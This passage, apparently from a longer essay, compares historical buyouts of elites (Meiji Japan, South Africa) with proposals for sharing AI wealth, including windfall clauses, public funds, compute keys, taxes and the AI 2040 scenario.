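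Ordinary samurai did worse. They had lived on hereditary stipends, which took up about a third of government spending, until the government replaced these with bonds in 1876. The interest on a typical samurai's bonds came to less than a labourer's wage. The government also banned most samurai from wearing swords, and it had already ended their monopoly on fighting by starting to conscript commoners. Several revolts followed. The largest came in 1877, when Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the Restoration of 1868, led tens of thousands of rebels from Satsuma. The new conscript army took about eight months to defeat them. Former lords, who had received far more per person, mostly stayed out of the revolts.

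Peasants paid for much of this through a land tax, which the government lowered after they rioted. They gained no say in return. When Japan elected its first parliament in 1890, only about 1% of the population could vote.

Both governments could have used force against owners who refused, and the owners knew it. Advanced AI would make force harder to use if the owners also controlled the best weapons. AI would also leave the public with little to offer them. Someone whose machines supply everything he wants has no use for bonds, and the government could pay him only with money it had taxed from people like him. Honours might hold their value better because rank would still be scarce. Japan gave its former lords noble titles in 1884, and many of them later sat in the upper house of parliament. But a founder probably wouldn't give up control of his company for a title unless he expected to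 lose control anyway.

### Guarantees in South Africa

Some rulers hold on to power because they fear what their successors would do with it. By the late 1980s, strikes, revolts in the black townships and foreign sanctions had made white rule in South Africa very hard to sustain, though the army could still have defended it for years. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC) in February 1990 and freed Nelson Mandela nine days later. The talks that followed broke down more than once, and about 14,000 people died in political violence before the election of April 1994.

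In 1992 Joe Slovo, a Communist leader allied with the ANC, proposed "sunset clauses" that would protect the outgoing elite for a limited time. The interim constitution of 1993 adopted much of his proposal. For five years, any party with at least 5% of the seats could claim a share of cabinet posts. Civil servants kept their jobs and pensions, property owners got legal protection, and people who had committed political crimes could expect an amnesty. The two sides also agreed on 34 principles that the permanent constitution had to follow and created a Constitutional Court to check that it did.

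Although the ANC had won 63% of the vote and could have been tempted to ignore the court, the assembly rewrote the first draft of the permanent constitution when the judges rejected it in 1996. De Klerk's party left the government that year, well before its guarantee of cabinet posts expired. The temporary guarantees had given the white elite some security during the years when nobody could know whether the court would work.

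The settlement transferred political control but left most wealth with its existing owners. The ANC had hoped to redistribute 30% of white-owned farmland within five years and managed about 1%. White South Africans also had protection beyond the constitution, because the new government needed their taxes, investment and skills. They in turn needed black workers.

An AI company's owners would have less of this protection. If they handed their models and data centres to a public body, it could run them without their help, so they would have to rely on the courts. They might refuse to hand them over, or keep a secret way to regain control. South Africa's white government dismantled its six nuclear bombs before it handed over power, so no one had to decide who would inherit them. Destroying an AI model would be much harder to accept if hospitals and power stations ran on it.

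### A stake in peace

People may also oppose a conflict because they own something it would damage. Before Israel's election of March 2015, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested this with 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters. They gave randomly chosen participants Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth about $50 or $100 and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks, without sending any political messages. A control group received no assets.

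Jha and Shayo (2019) reported that participants with assets were about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. These participants were also less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Narrow self-interest can't explain the result, since no one could expect a single vote to raise the value of a $100 portfolio. Following the market seems to have taught participants something about what conflict cost them.

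That is a large effect for such a small stake, but it comes from one election, and the participants were voters, not the leaders who decide on war. An earlier article by Jha studied a more elite group, members of the English parliament in the 1640s. Those who owned shares in overseas trading companies were more likely to side with parliament against the king, even if they were not merchants themselves. Because they had chosen to buy the shares, this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment.

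Shared ownership could still discourage war in a world of advanced AI, as long as war would destroy what people owned. If Chinese savers held shares in American data centres and Americans held shares in Chinese ones, an attack on either would cost both populations money. A government that expected to capture the data centres intact would be less deterred. Even if the savers came to oppose war, their views would matter only if their leaders had to listen to them.

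### Promises about profits that do not exist yet

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. The payments would depend on profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their example, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%. The table applies these rates to a world product of $100 trillion.

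| Yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10% |
| $20 trillion | $6.8 trillion | 34% |

A company might sign because the promise costs almost nothing today. If the losers shared in the payments, the promise would also insure the company against losing the race. Suppose ten equally matched companies each hold 1 unit, and one of them will end up with 1,000. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, a one-in-ten chance of winning is worth the same to each company as 2 units for certain. If the winner had to split 500 units among the other nine, that chance would be worth about 70 units. All ten should sign, but once the race is over, the winner has nothing to gain by paying.

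This logic leaves out the public unless the companies choose to include it. It also wouldn't persuade a founder with linear preferences, who wants to settle as many planets as possible. He would be indifferent to the pledge because it leaves his average winnings the same.

No leading AI company had publicly adopted the clause by late 2025, when OpenAI dropped a similar promise. In 2019 OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with everything above the cap going to its non-profit. The 2025 reorganisation replaced this arrangement with a stake of about 26% for the non-profit. The non-profit may do better this way if OpenAI is moderately successful, but it would do far worse if profits became astronomical, which was the situation the cap was meant for. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, but they negotiated other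 conditions and allowed OpenAI to remove the cap.

A contract would be somewhat harder to escape than OpenAI's cap, because someone outside the company could sue. The company could still move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed the contract, or spend them on more data centres and report no profit. A court could stop this only if it understood the company's accounts and could enforce its ruling against a company earning several percent of the world's economic output.

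### Public funds and foreign shareholders

A public wealth fund owns investments on behalf of citizens. Alaska has had one since 1976, when voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The dividend is popular, and many people assumed no politician would dare to cut it.

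In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for Alaska's dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto the following year because the constitution protected the fund's principal but not the dividend. Walker lost much of his support and dropped out of his re-election race in 2018, but the legislature has set the dividend through ordinary budget politics ever since. The dividend's popularity was not enough to protect it without a constitutional rule like the one that had protected the fund's savings for decades.

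A fund that owned AI companies would also need a rule about who casts its votes. If the government cast them, a president could control the companies as well as the army. Citizens could instead elect the fund's trustees, or each vote their own portion of the shares, though most small shareholders don't vote today.

In a 2025 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an "open global investment" model, in which private companies develop advanced AI under government regulation and anyone in the world may buy shares. He compared this with secret government projects like the one that built the atomic bomb. Foreigners who own part of a project have less reason to sabotage it or race against it, and company law already gives investors some rights that courts know how to enforce.

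People without savings would own no shares unless their governments invested for them. Investors would also get little control if founders kept shares with extra votes, as they have at Alphabet and Meta. The greatest weakness is that the host government could seize or freeze foreigners' shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. This showed that foreign assets can become unsafe when relations with the host country break down. The host would hesitate if other countries could retaliate, for instance by withholding the machines that make chips, but it would have less to fear once it no longer needed what they supply.

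### Chips and competition

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes AI chips as a future currency of economic power, because capable AI turns capital into labour and a country's strength would depend on how many chips it could run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest giving individuals rights to a share of computing power, which they could use or rent out. Such a right could give people leverage, whereas most other proposals offer only income.

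Suppose every adult held a digital key, and a fixed portion of the country's chips would run only while that key was active. If a fifth of adults switched off their keys in protest, a fifth of the chips would stop running. Citizens would regain something like the power to strike. They would face the same collective action problem as strikers, although switching off a key is much easier than going without wages for a month.

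The arrangement would fail if anyone could make chips that worked without the keys. It would need inspectors in the chip factories, and the inspectors would need some protection from the government and the companies they inspected. A government could also cancel the keys of people it called extremists. And if holders could sell their keys permanently, poor people might sell them in the first year, leaving the rich with both the chips and the power to withhold them.

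Competition policy would keep different elites from merging into one. Carvalho considers it a critical tool and describes how governments desperate for growth could give AI companies lighter rules than everyone else. That would help the companies buy energy, logistics and other firms until much of the economy had disappeared into an "AI black hole". Concerns about national security would then draw the companies into the state. By that point, the officials who were supposed to break them up might depend on them for defence.

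Breaking up a company divides control without spreading wealth. When the US Supreme Court split Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911, John D. Rockefeller received shares in each of them and became richer as their prices rose. A break-up order may also be reversed. A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in June 2000, an appeals court overturned the order a year later, and the justice department, under a new president, stopped seeking a break-up. Rivals and customers who benefit from competition can resist such reversals. But twenty competing AI companies might still employ hardly anyone, so Carvalho's remedy would prevent one company from dominating society without restoring ordinary people's bargaining power.

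### Which taxes would keep working

Governments could also tax assets without changing who owns them. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, surveyed the main proposals and asked which would still reduce inequality after AI had automated all essential work. Their answer depends on what stays scarce. They expect software to become abundant because it is easy to copy, but the chips and robots that run it to remain scarce because they take time and materials to build. Most income would therefore go to the owners of physical capital.

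This matters for a "token tax", a tax on the use of AI models. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers, 30 to owners of physical capital and 10 to owners of AI software. Years later it produces 1,000, of which 10 go to workers, 970 to owners of physical capital and 20 to owners of AI software. A 50% tax on software income would raise 5% of output at first but only 1% later. A 50% tax on income from physical capital would raise 15% of output at first and almost half later.

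Growiec and colleagues conclude that a token tax may help for a while but will eventually hardly matter. They assume that owners earn roughly what their property contributes to production. But if one company had no serious rivals and could charge far more than its models cost to run, income from software and the revenue from taxing it might both stay high.

They prefer either taxing capital to fund a basic income or giving everyone a share of the capital itself, which they call universal basic capital. In theory, a 100% tax on capital income, shared out equally, would give people the same incomes as equal ownership. But under the tax, a small group would still own the capital and have a strong incentive to move it abroad, understate its value and lobby for changes to the law. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect shares of the capital to be more secure than claims on a tax, provided that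 nobody may sell or accumulate the shares.

The owners may not even need to repeal anything, because the payment would lose its significance if legislators simply left it alone. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, and that owners would lobby to make it grow more slowly than their own income. If the economy grew by 30% a year, a fixed payment that began at 10% of average income would equal less than 1% of it ten years later. Something similar happened to the US federal minimum wage, which Congress left at $7.25 for more than fifteen years after 2009.

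Other taxes are harder to avoid. Land cannot move to a tax haven, and electricity meters already measure how much power a data centre uses. However, Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so such taxes may take a long time to raise enough. A tax on consumption could work well during the transition because it discourages investment less. It would fail if AI systems used most of the economy's output to build more machines, since that is not consumption.

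All these taxes work only where a government can enforce them. Most countries have no leading AI company, and much of the income from AI used there would go to owners abroad. One proposal in the survey would base a company's contributions on its sales in each country, so moving its headquarters would not reduce them. A poor country could enforce this by threatening to exclude the company, but it might suffer more from losing access to AI than the company would from losing that country's business.

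The table lists who could end each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who could end it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The company, by moving or reinvesting its profits | A court, if an outsider has the right to sue |
| Public wealth fund | The legislature, or a governor with a veto | Voters, and a constitution that protects payments as well as savings |
| Open global investment | The host government | Retaliation by countries it still needs |
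| Rights to computing power | Anyone who can make chips that ignore the keys | Inspectors in chip factories, and people who switch off their keys |
| Competition policy | The next government, or an appeals court | Rival companies and their customers |
| Tax on capital | The legislature, or owners who move abroad | Voters, and agreement with other countries |

Voters, courts and foreign governments, which appear repeatedly in the last column, have all restrained elites before, but advanced AI could weaken all three. Only the keys would give people a new way to resist.

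### Agreeing before anyone has won

Most of these arrangements would be easier to create now than after AI has replaced most workers. Voters can still remove a government that won't act, and employees can still refuse to build what a company wants. The companies also don't yet know which of them will win, so each has some reason to accept a rule that would bind the winner.

An early promise is more credible only if something continues to enforce it. Carvalho writes that after industrialisation, all advanced economies built welfare states to fend off the threat of revolution. Rich countries now spend a larger share of national income on pensions, health care and benefits than when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, although hardly anyone still fears a communist revolution. But workers and pensioners kept their votes, and most governments still depended on taxes from wages. So a concession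 can outlast the threat that produced it, as long as the people who benefit from it have other ways to defend it.

So the most useful early commitments would create leverage that citizens keep after their work is automated. A promise of $2,000 a month does not do this, but elected trustees who vote a public fund's shares might. Other possibilities are a court with its own AI systems and secure funding, or soldiers and military AI that put the law above the president's orders. Citizens have a strong interest in securing such commitments while a general strike would still hurt elites.

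Elites can use the same period to protect themselves. Billionaires financed the campaign for Proposition 42, California's ban on new taxes on financial assets. After it passed, ABC News reported that only another popular vote can repeal it. If workers lose their leverage before such a vote, the ban will have helped the owners of those assets.

Rules made in a hurry can also preserve mistakes. The men who wrote the US constitution in 1787 wanted the southern states to join, so they barred Congress from ending the slave trade before 1808 and forbade any amendment that would do so sooner. They also gave every state two senators and ruled that no state could lose its equal vote without its consent. By 2020 California had almost 70 times as many people as Wyoming, but they still had two senators each. People writing rules for AI in 2026 would know even less about the world those rules would govern.

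AI could make such errors much harder to correct, because it might enforce a rule perfectly. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a future in which people settle other stars and no distant government can police them. It suggests that every spacecraft carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that would stay stronger than anyone in the new colony and enforce a short code. The code would protect property rights and forbid creating suffering on an enormous scale or doing anything that could destroy the universe.

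Such a nightwatchman would solve the commitment problem, because two parties could ask it to enforce their contract and neither could break it. But Forethought calls the proposal a "lock-in event". A code that was too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, while people would get around one that was too narrow or too easy to change. A bug shared by every nightwatchman could be disastrous. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without very strong guarantees that the systems would enforce only the agreed code.

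Carvalho's paper opens with Edmund Burke's warning that a state with no means of changing cannot preserve itself. A constitution could heed this by protecting people's power to revise the rules more firmly than it protects any particular rule. It could make it very hard to take away anyone's vote or to put all military AI under one commander, and leave tax rates and the size of payments to ordinary legislation. This would not have satisfied the British slave owners or the white South Africans, who wanted specific guarantees. Temporary guarantees like Slovo's may be the best compromise, since they reassure an elite for a few years and then expire.

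### The dispute over AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a much more detailed bargain. *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it the United States and China put their AI chips under joint inspection and delay superintelligence until 2040. As Growiec and colleagues explain, governments would cap the production of robots and computing power and auction permits. The revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would need to buy permits before building anything, so the scheme would be harder to evade than a tax on profits.

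The scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) ties the dividend to the amount of computing power. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Around 2040, AI systems that people have learned to trust take final control of weapons, while human governments continue to decide policy. The AI in charge of nuclear missiles would refuse a president who tried to use them in a coup.

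The argument was mostly about the epilogue, which describes how people divide up space. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project moved this material out of the main text because its team worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim to a portion of the universe and may sell it, and universal rights forbid slavery and torture. But people who were rich before superintelligence can buy others' claims, so those with fortunes in the 2030s may end up owning galaxies permanently. Everyone else would be poorer than these owners but far richer than almost anyone in 2026.

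Defenders think this is a good bargain if the political system stays stable and the rights hold. Elites would accept it easily because they would lose nothing they now have. Astral Codex Ten wrote in an earlier post that even if a few oligarchs captured everything, which it considered unlikely, a person's worst case might be owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give wealth away.

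Critics replied that the inequality would extend beyond luxuries to how long people could live or think, because energy would limit both. Someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. They also argued that property brings power, because the rich can spend it on changing the rules. And if people believe they will keep for ever whatever they own when superintelligence arrives, they have reason to grab as much as possible now and to oppose any safety measure that might delay their reward.

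Whether fortunes would concentrate depends on how many people sold their claims. One reader, commenting on the *AI 2040* announcement on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of them. Russia's experience suggests that ownership could still concentrate. In 1992 the government gave about 148 million citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers for a few dollars, and within a decade a small group controlled much of Russian industry, though some of the largest fortunes came from later, rigged auctions. People who receive $1.6 million a year would be under much less pressure to sell.

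Some critics would ban the sale of claims, as many countries ban the sale of votes and organs. Growiec and colleagues attach the same condition to universal basic capital. A ban would stop some trades that both sides wanted. Another suggestion is to distribute only part of space at first and leave the rest to later generations, who could correct earlier mistakes. That would also reduce the reward for seizing everything now.

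All of this assumes that property rights would survive, which *On Owning Galaxies* disputes. One reader replied that companies were more likely to build AI that followed their written instructions than AI that redistributed all wealth for the good of humanity. If so, some form of property might survive, and the people who wrote the instructions would have decided which form.

The epilogue's bargain therefore depends on keeping wealth separate from the power to change the rules. Forethought would let everyone vote on changes to the nightwatchmen's code. But if people could copy their minds into computers, the owner of a thousand galaxies could create trillions of voters who agreed with him. A rule against counting these copies' votes would have to be in force before anyone could make copies, and the people best placed to make them would gain the most from delaying it.
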